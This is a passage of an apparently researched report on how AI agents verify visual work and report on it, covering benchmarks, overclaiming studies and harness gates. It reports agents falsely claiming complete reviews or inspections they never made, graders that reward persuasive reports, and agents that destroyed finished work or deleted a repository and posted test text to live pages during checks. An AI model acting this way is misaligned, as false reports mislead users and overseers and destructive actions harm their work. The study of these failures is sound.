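A late repair can also destroy finished work. This happened in 7 of the 224 *VibeVideoBench* runs that ended without a playable video. In one of them, DeepSeek's agent had checked its video twice, but one minute before the deadline it started re-encoding it over the original file. The encoding didn't finish in time, leaving only a broken 0.26 MB file. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only system that delivered all 239 videos. Diao and colleagues found that it made a complete version first, worked only on copies after that, and usually finished more than 20 minutes early.

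## What agents claim in their final reports

An agent ends its run by telling the user what it made and, often, how it checked the result. Few users follow the tool calls, so most rely on this report until they open the file. The report can be wrong about the file, the agent's checks, or both.

### Four kinds of report

When an agent makes a 20-slide deck and reports that the layout is fine, readers can look in the log of its tool calls to see what it based that claim on.

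| Kind of report | What the agent writes | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| True report of a sound check | "I viewed all 20 slides after the last edit and found no overlaps" | Images of all 20 slides, rendered and opened after the last write |
| Confident report resting on a pseudo-check | "The deck looks good" | A file listing and some extracted text, but no images |
| Partial check stretched to the whole | "I checked the slides and the layout is clean" | Images of 5 slides, or of all 20 before a late edit |
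| Report of an inspection that never took place | "I rendered the deck and looked at every slide" | No render and no image of any slide |

Only the last case is a fabrication, because the agent describes an event that isn't in its log. In the second and third cases, the agent did run the checks, but they can't support the conclusion it drew. The agent that made the hotel slide belongs in the second row, because it wrote that the presentation looked good after reading a list of shapes. Most readers would take "looks good" to mean that the agent had looked at the presentation, so an agent can mislead people without inventing anything.

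The difference between the last two rows depends on the report's wording. If the agent in the third row had written that it checked all 20 slides after opening only 5, it would have invented 15 inspections. "Fabrication" here refers only to the statement, because a log of tool calls can't show whether a model meant to deceive anyone. The term also doesn't depend on the quality of the slides. An agent can truthfully report that it viewed every slide even if it missed an overlap, and it can invent an inspection of a deck that has no errors.

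### Claims of success in video editing

*TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) gave 16 agents 56 video-editing jobs, such as cutting a one-minute commercial from about four hours of footage. To pass, an edit had to have the right format, avoid faults such as long silences and repeated footage, and meet the brief's explicit requirements. Three AI judges also had to rate it well enough against a professional's edit of the same material. The agents passed in 125 of 896 runs (14.0%).

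Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the final message of every run, and the researchers checked the labels. Agents claimed full success in 93% of runs, including 95.5% of the edits that failed a test. That is about 833 claims. Even if all 125 successful runs were among them,

$$P(\text{solved} \mid \text{claims full success}) \le \frac{125}{833} \approx 0.15$$

A user who ignored the message and used the average would have estimated the chance at 14%, so the claim added almost no information.

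Many of these claims were overconfident rather than plainly false. Of the 771 unsuccessful runs, 562 failed only the comparison with the professional's edit. An agent has some grounds for reporting success if it follows every instruction but delivers a duller video than a professional would. The comparison is also unreliable for single videos, where the AI judges agreed with the majority of human editors only slightly more often than chance (kappa = 0.15).

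That excuse doesn't apply to the 176 delivered videos that failed on format, content or the brief. Overall, 738 delivered videos failed at least one test. If the 95.5% refers to all of these, agents didn't claim full success for only about 33. Even if all 33 were among the 176, agents claimed full success for the other 143, or 81%. Agents most often failed the brief by leaving out a required spoken line. Those working in code missed 5.9% of these lines, although they could have used their transcription tool to check for them.

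Of the 15 agents that worked in code, 14 checked their own render in 86 to 100% of runs, so a lack of checking doesn't explain the claims. But they mostly checked for technical defects. Only 5.5% of the problems they reported after a check concerned pacing, story or the choice of shots, compared with 66% of the human editors' notes.

Part of that gap comes from the setup. The editors watched the agent's version next to the professional's, and when they preferred the professional's, 95% of their notes praised something in it, while only 44% named a problem in the agent's. The agents had no better version to compare theirs with. They also saw the footage mostly as still frames, which can't show whether a shot drags. Gupta and colleagues didn't sort the claims into the four kinds, but agents that nearly always check for defects and nearly always report full success are probably overstating a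 partial check more often than claiming one they never ran.

### "Verified" videos that broke the specification

Agents in VibeVideoBench draw videos with code, and their written instructions included "finish with honest verification results". Diao and colleagues looked at videos that played but broke the specification, for instance by having the wrong length or frame rate or lacking their source project. They give counts for two of the nine systems.

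| Model | Playable videos | Broke the specification | Agent still claimed verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 11 | 3 |

The table has too few cases to show which model is more honest. The count also appears to rely on words such as "verified", "confirmed" and "ffprobe" (a program that reads a video's format), so an agent that correctly verified the resolution but forgot the source project would count as having made a false claim. Code can check nearly all of these requirements, so the count shows little about whether agents claim visual checks they didn't do.

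Astra's false claims of verification affected about 4% of its playable videos, because it rarely broke the specification. The agents in TIMELINE-BENCH had much the same habit, but they usually failed, so their claims were mostly wrong. How often a claim of success misleads the user depends on how often the agent fails, as well as on how it writes its reports.

### Stretched checks and invented ones

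The best evidence on which kinds of false report are common comes from coding rather than visual work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

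To find out what such claims look like, they used a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some of their types lie close to the kinds in the table above:

| Kind of report | Nearest type in the study | Share of 339 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on a pseudo-check | An intermediate result treated as proof that something works | 16.5% |
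| Partial check or work stretched to the whole | Overstated completeness | 32.4% |
| Check of one version credited to another | Work or results assigned to the wrong state of the artifact | 3.5% |
| Action that never took place | Misreported history of actions | 3.8% |

In one case of the first type, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond test against a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user first tried it. In a case of the third type, an agent pushed a fix to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version.

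The last row is an upper limit on invented actions in this collection, because it also includes mistakes about when an action happened or what it changed. The shares don't describe all false reports, because a developer notices a plugin that hangs but has little reason to check whether the agent really opened a file.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested that second kind of claim directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave twelve models large collections of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent or one of its helper agents. Even by that standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what the agents told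 the user in those runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last column shows the text equivalent of claiming to have looked at slides the agent never opened. Such claims are far more common here than in the developers' conversations, probably in large part because these agents had to describe their own reading, whereas a coding agent mostly describes its code. Smyth and colleagues also made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore don't carry over to a 20-slide deck, but they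 suggest that an agent asked to confirm that it viewed every slide may say it did even if it didn't.

Checking a report against the agent's log can catch most of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the logs and a guide to typical discrepancies. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

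### What the developers report

AI companies now track whether models overstate what they have completed in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates the model as less likely than previous models to "falsely claim to have completed tasks". The executive summary gives no figure for the improvement. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, because it more often obeyed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when the harm seemed low.

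OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That count doesn't measure how often either model overstated its success, though according to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors seen in coding.

Two secondary accounts of Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give different impressions. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes internal sessions in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Both accounts can be right, because a low rate on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. Fable 5, for example, also falsely claimed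 a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete file reviews. None of these figures separately measures claims about looking at a picture.

### Why agents overstate

The most charitable explanation is poor calibration, meaning that the agent is more confident than its accuracy justifies. This fits the video edits well, because an agent that checks still frames for defects and finds none may have no sign that the pacing is poor. It fits the file reviews badly, because there the agent was wrong about its own actions, and the record of them was in its context. An agent might lose track of one file among many, but that doesn't easily explain why false claims of a complete review were roughly as common among agents that had covered less than a tenth of the material as among those that had covered almost all of it.

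Imitation could explain that uniformity. People usually write a completion report once the work is complete, so a model trained on human writing may have learned that these reports announce success and mention checks. It would then write much the same report whether the work was good or bad. Imitation alone doesn't easily explain why Grok 4.6's reports mostly didn't mention the gap while Fable 5's mostly denied it, since both models presumably learned from a lot of similar text. That difference more likely comes from their later training and their different harnesses.

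Training could also reward the false claim directly. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a report of complete work and $h$ to an honest report of partial work, and catches a false claim with probability $c$, in which case it gives 0. When the work is incomplete, claiming success earns more on average if

$$1 - c > h$$

If $h$ were 0.4 and $c$ were 0.3, for example, the false claim would earn 0.7 and the honest report 0.4. For a grader that reads only the final message, $c$ is close to zero because the grader will catch very few false claims.

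There is some evidence that this happens. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its older model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which amounts to raising $h$. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose without any improvement in its accuracy.

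A reward can have this effect even if no grader accepts a false claim. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports, the reward doesn't distinguish between finishing a task and saying it is finished, and the model may learn only to say it. The problem would appear later, when the model reports finishing longer, more tedious work that it hasn't finished.

Of the three explanations, persuasive reward is the best supported for agents' false claims about their own actions, and poor calibration is the best supported for overrated video edits, but more than one can apply at once. None of these studies changed how a model was trained. Researchers could separate the explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also reads the log. They could also test the model before and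 after reinforcement learning, since a habit learned by imitation should already be present beforehand.

### What a user loses by relying on the report

A false report takes time to sort out even when the user notices it. In the developers' conversations, resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These minutes exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing.

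False claims can do more harm when nobody challenges them. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the rest still needed a review, while a user who believes a false claim has no reason to check again.

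Users can often check visual work faster than the agent did. Paging through a 20-slide deck takes a minute or two and reveals a double title or a missing logo, regardless of what the agent reported. But a 15-minute video takes 15 minutes to watch, so users will be more tempted to trust the report. Some faults also stay hidden when the user opens the file, such as a typed total where the spreadsheet needed a formula.

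## Experiments that require, remove or reassign visual inspection

Correlations can't establish how much visual inspection helps, so researchers have also required agents to inspect their output, withheld images from them, or assigned the inspection to a separate reviewer. The results so far range from no measurable effect to two-thirds fewer slides with serious layout faults.

### OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5

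*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, OpenAI, October 2025) reports the earliest of these experiments. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations and take them about seven hours each on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's deliverable with a human's without being told which is which. GPT-5 lost these comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions.

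Many of GPT-5's formatting errors were obvious, so the team wrote a prompt that made it check its work in five mandatory steps:

1. Convert every visual deliverable to PNG images with LibreOffice, one image per page or slide.
2. Display the images and look for text or graphics that are cut off, overlapping, distorted, blank or hard to read, zooming in where necessary.
3. For highly visual files, write programs that check for blank pages, content that runs off the page, unintended overlaps and any page limit.
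4. Summarize what the request asks for, and match it to the part of the deliverable that answers it.
5. Just before submitting, confirm that the deliverables are exactly the right files, and open each one to make sure it isn't corrupted.

If a step revealed a formatting problem, the agent had to fix it and start again from step 1, so every repair had to be checked too. The prompt also included a warning that the agent would fail the task if it skipped the first step.

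| Measure | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected their deliverables as images | 15% | 97% |
| PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |
| PDFs with black squares in them | over half | none |
| Win rate in human comparisons | | 5 points higher |

The first row shows the clearest result. A forceful prompt made GPT-5 do a visual inspection almost every time, with no change to the model.

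The changes in the other rows are harder to attribute to visual inspection, because the prompt contained many other rules. One rule banned the non-breaking hyphen on the grounds that it will "render poorly on some people's computers". Programs often draw a box when a font lacks a character, so this ban is the most likely reason the black squares vanished. A preview might not have caught the squares, since the agent previews the file on its own machine and they may appear only on the reader's.

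The prompt also required LibreOffice for PDFs, because files from other libraries sometimes showed odd artifacts. It recommended the Noto fonts, asked for charts at least half as wide as the page, and discouraged complicated drawings built from overlaid shapes. Any of these rules, or the programs in step 3, could reduce formatting errors even if the agent never looked at a slide. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the improvement "can be partially attributed" to the increase in inspection.

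It's still possible to work out roughly how much the looking could have done. Suppose it deserves all the credit for the better PowerPoint files. Let $p$ be the share of decks that have a serious error before any inspection, and $r$ the share of those decks that an inspection cleans up. Then

$$p\,(1 - 0.15\,r) = 0.86, \qquad p\,(1 - 0.97\,r) = 0.64$$

which gives $p \approx 0.90$ and $r \approx 0.30$. Even with all the credit, inspection cleaned up only about 30% of the faulty decks, and if the other rules helped, it cleaned up fewer. This assumes that agents inspected PowerPoint files as often as other deliverables. A deck also counts as faulty until its last serious error is gone, so the agent may have fixed more than 30% of the individual errors. In a deck with two errors, for example, an agent that fixes each one 55% of the time cleans up the whole deck 30% of the time.

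The gain in win rate is valuable to anyone who delivers such work, but it is even harder to attribute to the preview. The experts judged content as well as appearance, and the prompt also told GPT-5 to be concise and to match its work to the request.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer agents often inspect their output without a special prompt, as they did in 95% of the VibeVideoBench runs. Requiring such an agent to inspect its output can affect only the remaining 5% of runs. With GPT-5's values for $p$ and $r$, raising inspection from 95% to 100% would reduce the share of faulty decks by 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.05, or about 1.3 percentage points, instead of 22.

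### Four ways to get the work checked

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used VisualBench, a set of 18 visual and interactive tasks, to compare ways of organizing the checks. Agents had to make things like a brick-breaking game, a kanban board, a storm at sea, a 3D lamp configurator and a terminal dashboard. None of the tasks involves making a slide deck or an office document. The closest are an animated concert poster and a web page for exploring messy sales data.

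Seven models did each task with and without extra checking. Raters from an internal company team then compared two artifacts by the same model side by side, without knowing which was which. They followed a checklist for each task, with steps such as dragging a fourth card into a column that should hold only three. The score, net preference, is the share of comparisons a method wins minus the share it loses. A method that wins 40%, loses 30% and ties the rest has a net preference of +10 points.

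Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of intervention on these tasks:

- Initial instructions: a paragraph in the system prompt tells the agent to run what it made, render anything a person will look at, and fix what is wrong.
- Reminders: a message after each edit, up to four times, asks for much the same.
- Completion gate: when the agent tries to finish, or when it has used 80% of its time, a message asks it to recheck its work. The agent may then stop whenever it likes.
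- Independent review: a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, starts with a fresh context, tests the artifact in the agent's sandbox and reports any defects. The agent revises its work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

The reviewer received the task and the agent's changes to the files, either alone or with a record of the agent's whole run. Both versions came with and without a requirement to look at the rendered artifact. The middle column of this table is a simple average of the other six models' results.

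| Intervention | Net preference, all seven models | Without Qwen3.8-Max | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | −3.2 | −3.5 | 2 of 7 |
| Reminders after edits | −3.2 | −4.3 | 3 of 7 |
| Early recheck | +2.7 | +2.2 | 5 of 7 |
| Review of the changes | +21.2 | +11.0 | 7 of 7 |
| Review of the changes, look required | +23.8 | +12.7 | 7 of 7 |
| Review with the whole run | +13.2 | +3.6 | 6 of 7 |
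| Review with the whole run, look required | +21.6 | +9.8 | 5 of 7 |

Qwen3.8-Max gets its own column because it accounts for about half of the headline result. Its net preference was between +71 and +92 in the four review designs, while no other model got above +27.4 in any of them. A score of +92 means the reviewed version won at least 92% of the comparisons. But Qwen3.8-Max gained almost nothing from the self-checks, and reviews raised its accuracy on two coding benchmarks by only 2 to 13 points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this pattern. Perhaps the model kept leaving a fault that it couldn't recognize but a reviewer found easily, or something went wrong in its baseline runs.

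#### What 18 tasks can bear

The study reports no confidence intervals, but it's easy to estimate how wide they would be. Each model did each task twice, which makes 18 × 7 × 2 = 252 runs per design. If these were independent comparisons with a share $w$ of wins and $l$ of losses, the standard error of the net preference would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{252}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

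A 95% interval would then extend at most about 12 points in either direction, or about 10 if a third of the comparisons were ties. So the results for instructions, reminders and the early recheck are compatible with no effect, a modest gain or a modest loss. The −3.2 result is too small to establish that telling an agent to look makes its work worse.

The true uncertainty is larger, because every model was tested on the same 18 tasks. If reviews happen to suit some of these tasks especially well, testing more models won't reveal it. For example, if the true effect varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 18 tasks would be uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, even with unlimited runs. The published results are broken down by model and not by task, so nobody outside the team can tell how much the effect varied.

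The agreement between models is more convincing than the averages. Reviewing the changes helped all seven models, both with and without the required visual inspection. If reviews did nothing and each model's result were a coin flip, all seven would come out positive once in 128 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the models shared their tasks and their reviewer. The agreement is still good evidence that an independent review helps on work like this, though how much it helps is far less certain.

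#### The share that comes from looking

Requiring the reviewer to do a visual inspection added 2.6 points when the reviewer had only the changes and 8.4 when it also had the whole run. The interval for a difference between two designs is even wider than for one design, so either gain could be due to chance. In both cases five models did better and two did worse. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, at least five of the seven would do better 23% of the time.

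These comparisons change both what the reviewer must do and what it can do, because Zhang and colleagues turned on its viewing tool only in the versions that required visual inspection. Without the tool, the reviewer had only the code, commands and their text output to work with, and it still added 21.2 points. Most of the benefit of a second opinion on VisualBench evidently didn't depend on seeing the picture.

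The tasks probably explain much of this. A reviewer can test how a game or spreadsheet behaves without looking at it, and raters were told not to let polish outweigh missing functions unless appearance was the point of the task. Slides have few functions apart from their appearance, so visual inspection should matter more for them. This is a guess, because VisualBench has no slide tasks to test it on.

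When the researchers required visual inspection, the reviewer had to mark any visual requirement as unverified unless it had viewed a render. For anything that moves, it had to capture two frames well apart in time and compare them. If the frames were identical, the animation counted as failed, even if each one looked good on its own.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reviewers with the whole run did better than reviewers with only the changes, so the extra context isn't harmful in general. This weakens one possible explanation for the larger gain with the whole run, which is that a reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning may adopt its belief that everything works, and a picture could correct that belief.

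#### Why self-checking did so little

The initial instructions, much like OpenAI's prompt, told agents to render their work and look at it. OpenAI's team counted how many agents did so, but Zhang and colleagues report such counts only for Terminal-Bench. There, agents ran some command within two turns of 90 to 97% of the reminders, but a recognizable check followed only 58 to 72% of them. On VisualBench, agents may have ignored the instruction, looked in the baseline runs too, or looked and missed the defects. The net preference of −3.2 doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

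Self-checks can also do damage, which might cancel some of their benefit. In one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a server that publishes files from a code repository. With the initial instructions, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost the publishing script, and failed, while a run without the instructions passed. On the same task, Kimi K2.7 Code responded to an early recheck by publishing test text to the live pages and left it there. The rules forbade the independent reviewer to change the deliverable and required it to keep its experiments in a separate folder.

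A text-searching task shows the reviewer's advantage most clearly. MiniMax M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates on lines that also contain an IP address. It tested the pattern on lines that gave the address before the date, and declared success. The reviewer tried a line with the date first, got no match and reported the failure, and the agent corrected the pattern. MiniMax had assumed in both its pattern and its tests that the address comes first, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In another task, the reviewer correctly identified a fault in GLM-5.2's program, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could repair the fault.

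The same kinds of intervention look rather different on the two coding benchmarks, where automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct:

| Intervention | VisualBench (net preference) | Terminal-Bench (accuracy) | SWE-bench Verified (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | −3.2 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Reminders after edits | −3.2 | +5.4 | −0.3 |
| Early recheck | +2.7 | +4.8 | +4.1 |
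| Review of the changes | +21.2 | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Review with the whole run | +13.2 | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The columns use different units, so only their order is comparable. Self-checking helped a little more consistently on code, perhaps because a failed program returns an error message and a bad layout doesn't. Reviews did best on all three benchmarks. They added little to the total cost, 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the reviewer was an inexpensive model. A second round of review raised Terminal-Bench accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6%, but two further rounds added only half a percentage point.

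### Replacing every image with text

*VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) ran the opposite experiment in November, taking the pictures away from agents that write code for Blender to see what they lose. The benchmark has 242 tasks in which an agent makes a rough gray animation of a film scene, with the right people, movements, camera positions and cuts. Half of the score comes from rules that check the 3D scene directly. For the other half, Gemini 4 judges from the video whether a viewer could recognize what is happening.

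The team reran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight tasks, replacing every image it would have received with a text placeholder. The intervals in this table are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Score | Average change without images | Standard deviation across tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scene, checked by rules | −0.1 | 4 | −3.4 to +3.2 |
| Video, judged by Gemini 4 | −1.6 | 16 | −15.0 to +11.8 |
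| Overall | −0.8 | 6 | −5.8 to +4.2 |

Eight tasks are too few to establish that the images were useless, even though the average change was only −0.8 points. The overall score of a single task changed by 5.5 points on average, up or down, and the changes mostly canceled out. Some of this movement is presumably ordinary variation between runs. The data are compatible with an average loss of almost 6 points, about a third of the gap between the best and worst of the 11 agents on the benchmark. For the half of the score that depends on how the video looks, a loss of 15 points is possible.

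An agent can also do the eight tasks fairly well without visual inspection. The input was a script of several hundred words describing where the characters stand and when they move. The agent writes the coordinates itself, so it can check many of them by arithmetic. It also still received Blender's error messages as text, which agents evidently use well. Across the whole benchmark, runs that called commands Blender no longer supports scored no worse than other runs, because the agents later repaired the calls.

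Pictures mattered much more when the agent had to copy one. Chen and colleagues took five tasks that started from a reference video and replaced the video with a written description based on the hidden answers. The same agent's score rose by 15.6 points. An agent that reads videos this badly may also learn little from pictures of its own work.

The comments agents wrote after looking support the same conclusion. In 1,377 of the 2,582 runs with comments on a render, the agent wrote that the render matched the reference or looked right. Those runs had wrong camera angles about as often as the others (a difference of −0.8 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +2.1). Framing errors, which are easier to see at a glance, were 2.1 points less common when the agent approved the render.

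A viewer can notice some errors only by comparing the output with the request, as with the missing logo on the hotel slide. One task asked for a video of riders turning at eye level, and a weak agent filmed them from high above an empty lot. The video looked fine, and Gemini 4 gave it 95.5 out of 100.

### Removing the reviewer from a slide generator

Removing the visual check had a clear effect in an experiment on slides, the most relevant case for this report. *Beyond Code and Pixels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SlidesWeaver, a slide generator that divides the work among several agents. In one of its two modes, it writes the text first and then plans each slide as a small web page. A judge agent examines the rendered plan and repairs overflow, overlaps and bad spacing without changing the words. An image model then adds the pictures.

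The team generated decks for 72 requests with three language models and two image models, then repeated the process without the judge. Both versions started from the same material, which the system had produced before the judging step. The team then counted slides with severe overlap, clipped content or objects off the page. The table averages the results for the two image models.

| Language model | Faulty slides with the judge | Faulty slides without it |
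|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Average | 5% | 15% |

Without the judge, three times as many slides had a serious fault. The increase was smallest for GPT-5.4, which made the fewest faulty plans to begin with. A model that scored the decks for visual richness and composition gave those made with the judge 3.15 out of 5 and those made without it 3.02, so the judge mostly prevented faults and did little to make the slides more attractive.

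When Zhou and colleagues instead removed the rough picture that an image model draws to suggest a composition, the slides became much more alike, but the share of faulty slides rose only from 5% to 6%. This suggests that the drop doesn't come from removing just any part of the system.

This is good evidence for a checking step, but it doesn't show how much seeing the rendered page contributes. The judge also has the exact positions of the boxes in the web page, and it repairs faults as well as finding them. Code can measure overlap, clipping and objects off the page, so a script that reported these faults to the same agent might have achieved much of the same reduction.

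### The results side by side

The last two rows of the table refer back to Heo and colleagues' comparison on audio and video tasks and *ReDeck*'s test of less frequent layout reports.

| Experiment | Who looks | What the researchers compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | The agent | A prompt with five checks and many other rules, against an ordinary one | Decks with serious errors fell from 86% to 64%, win rate rose 5 points |
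| Zhang and colleagues | The agent | Instructions, reminders or an early recheck, against none | Net preference −3.2, −3.2 and +2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reviewer without a viewing tool | A review, against none | Net preference +21.2, or +13.2 with the whole run |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reviewer that must look | The same review without a viewing tool | 2.6 points more, or 8.4 with the whole run |
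| Chen and colleagues | The agent | Text placeholders, against images | Score changed by −0.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | A separate judge, which also repairs | No judge, against a judge | Faulty slides rose from 5% to 15% |
| Heo and colleagues | The agent | Image viewing, against text only | Between 2 fewer and 1 more task solved out of 105 |
| *ReDeck* | Nobody, code measures the render | A report after every edit, against every eighth | Clean rate 91.5% against 82.1% |

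The two slide experiments with the largest effects both counted layout faults, which an agent can find by looking at the page or measuring it. The experiments with small effects mostly scored things an agent can learn little about even by looking at every frame, such as whether a game works, where a camera stands or what someone says in a recording. A check should help most with the faults it can detect, so a result from one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

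The unit of counting matters too. Zhou and colleagues counted faulty slides, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues counted files with at least one serious error. Suppose a deck has 20 slides and faults occur independently. If 15% of the slides are faulty, the chance that the deck has at least one is

$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 96\%$$

With 5% faulty slides, the share of faulty decks is still about 64%. A judge that eliminates two thirds of the faulty slides therefore reduces that share by only a third. Individual slides in GPT-5's PowerPoint files could have improved more than the modest improvement in whole files suggests, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check.

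Who does the checking also seems to matter. On VisualBench, the early recheck and the review both gave agents another chance to work on the artifact, but the recheck achieved much less, so extra work alone doesn't explain the reviewer's success. The reviewer had a fresh context and was also a different model from every agent it reviewed, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Jin and colleagues found that models were unusually lenient toward their own errors even in a fresh conversation, which suggests that using a different model matters.

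An inexpensive experiment could test how much seeing the rendered slides helps. All the agents would start from the same drafts and follow the same rules about fonts, characters and software. One group would get no feedback, a second would get measurements as text, a third would get rendered pages, and in the fourth a separate reviewer would get the rendered pages. Logs would have to record who opened the pages and when, and people who don't know which group a slide came from would count its faults. Each group would need about 680 slides, or 35 decks of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in faulty slides from 15% to 10%. It would need more if faults cluster in certain decks, which they probably do.

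## Building inspection into tools, agent software and training

Developers can build visual inspection into an agent's written instructions, its tools, its harness or the model's training. This choice affects whether the model can skip an inspection, because a model can ignore a written instruction but a harness can make the inspection mandatory.

### Written instructions

Instructions to inspect the output take almost no effort to add. In its slide skill, Anthropic tells the agent to render the deck as images, look for faults, and recheck the affected slides after a repair, much as OpenAI does in its GDPval prompt.

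Kim and colleagues tested Claude Code with Anthropic's skill on their 183 slide-editing tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, it made all the requested changes without damaging anything else in 73.8% of the tasks. This score comes from comparing files, so it doesn't measure whether the agent rendered its slides or whether the slides looked right.

In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build websites, some from a written description and some by copying a screenshot. Before submitting its work, the agent had to run a command called webshot, open the resulting picture and compare it with the design section by section. The instructions did not allow it to rely on average colors or text recognition instead, because judging borders and spacing "require[s] visual inspection". The paper also reports how often the agent followed these instructions.

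The agent was required to run webshot in the copying tasks, but at the start of training it did so at least once in only 79.8% of them. The share fell to 66.9% and later recovered to 78.7%. The logs don't cover every run in full, so the true shares may be somewhat higher, but a fair number of runs apparently skipped the check.

### Screenshots that go stale

Webshot builds the website, opens it in a browser and saves a screenshot. It also saves a file of measurements, including the length of the page's text and a list of images that failed to load. If the text length is zero, the page never appeared, usually because of a syntax error.

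When a build fails, the agent may be looking at a screenshot of an earlier version. The tool returns a nonzero code, which the instructions define as "the image you are viewing is stale". This warning works only if the agent reads the code and remembers the rule. Deleting the old screenshot before each build would be safer, because the agent would then find no screenshot after a failed build. Neither approach helps if the build succeeds and the agent edits the page again without taking another screenshot.

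An agent can also call a tool to open an image without the model receiving it. In one run, the agent cropped the design it had to copy and opened the crop twice, then did the same with a larger crop. All four attempts to open an image returned a notice that the harness had left the image out, so counting calls in the log would wrongly show four inspections. The final page still contained placeholder content and earned a reward of 0.031 out of 1.

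### A gate that accepts only views made after the last edit

A harness can deal with both problems by recording which pictures reached the model and when. This sketch of a completion gate does so for a slide deck:

```
when the agent tries to finish:
    unseen = slides with no view since their last change
    if unseen is empty:
        accept the deck
    else if refusals < 3:
        refusals = refusals + 1
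        render the unseen slides and show them to the agent
    else:
        deliver the deck and tell the user which slides are unseen
```

A view counts only if the harness rendered the image from the current version of the slide and the model received that image. In the earlier example, where the agent edits slides 4 and 11 but looks again only at slide 4, the gate would show it slide 11. The agent could then finish, or fix the slide and go through the gate again.

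The hard part is detecting when a slide has changed, because an agent can edit a deck with any script and the harness can't rely on a list of editing tools. The harness can instead render the whole deck at the end and compare each slide with the last image of it that the model received. This catches even an edit to the slide master. It also saves money, because the model doesn't have to view unchanged slides again. If the agent has viewed all 20 slides and then changes four, the gate adds four images instead of 20.

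The limit on refusals prevents an endless loop, but the last repair may go unseen. Setting the limit at three is arbitrary, and nobody seems to have tested this exact gate on slides. Even a perfect version would only guarantee that the model received the final image, and the model could still fail to notice the missing logo.

### Raven-Design: a reviewer for slides the agent skipped

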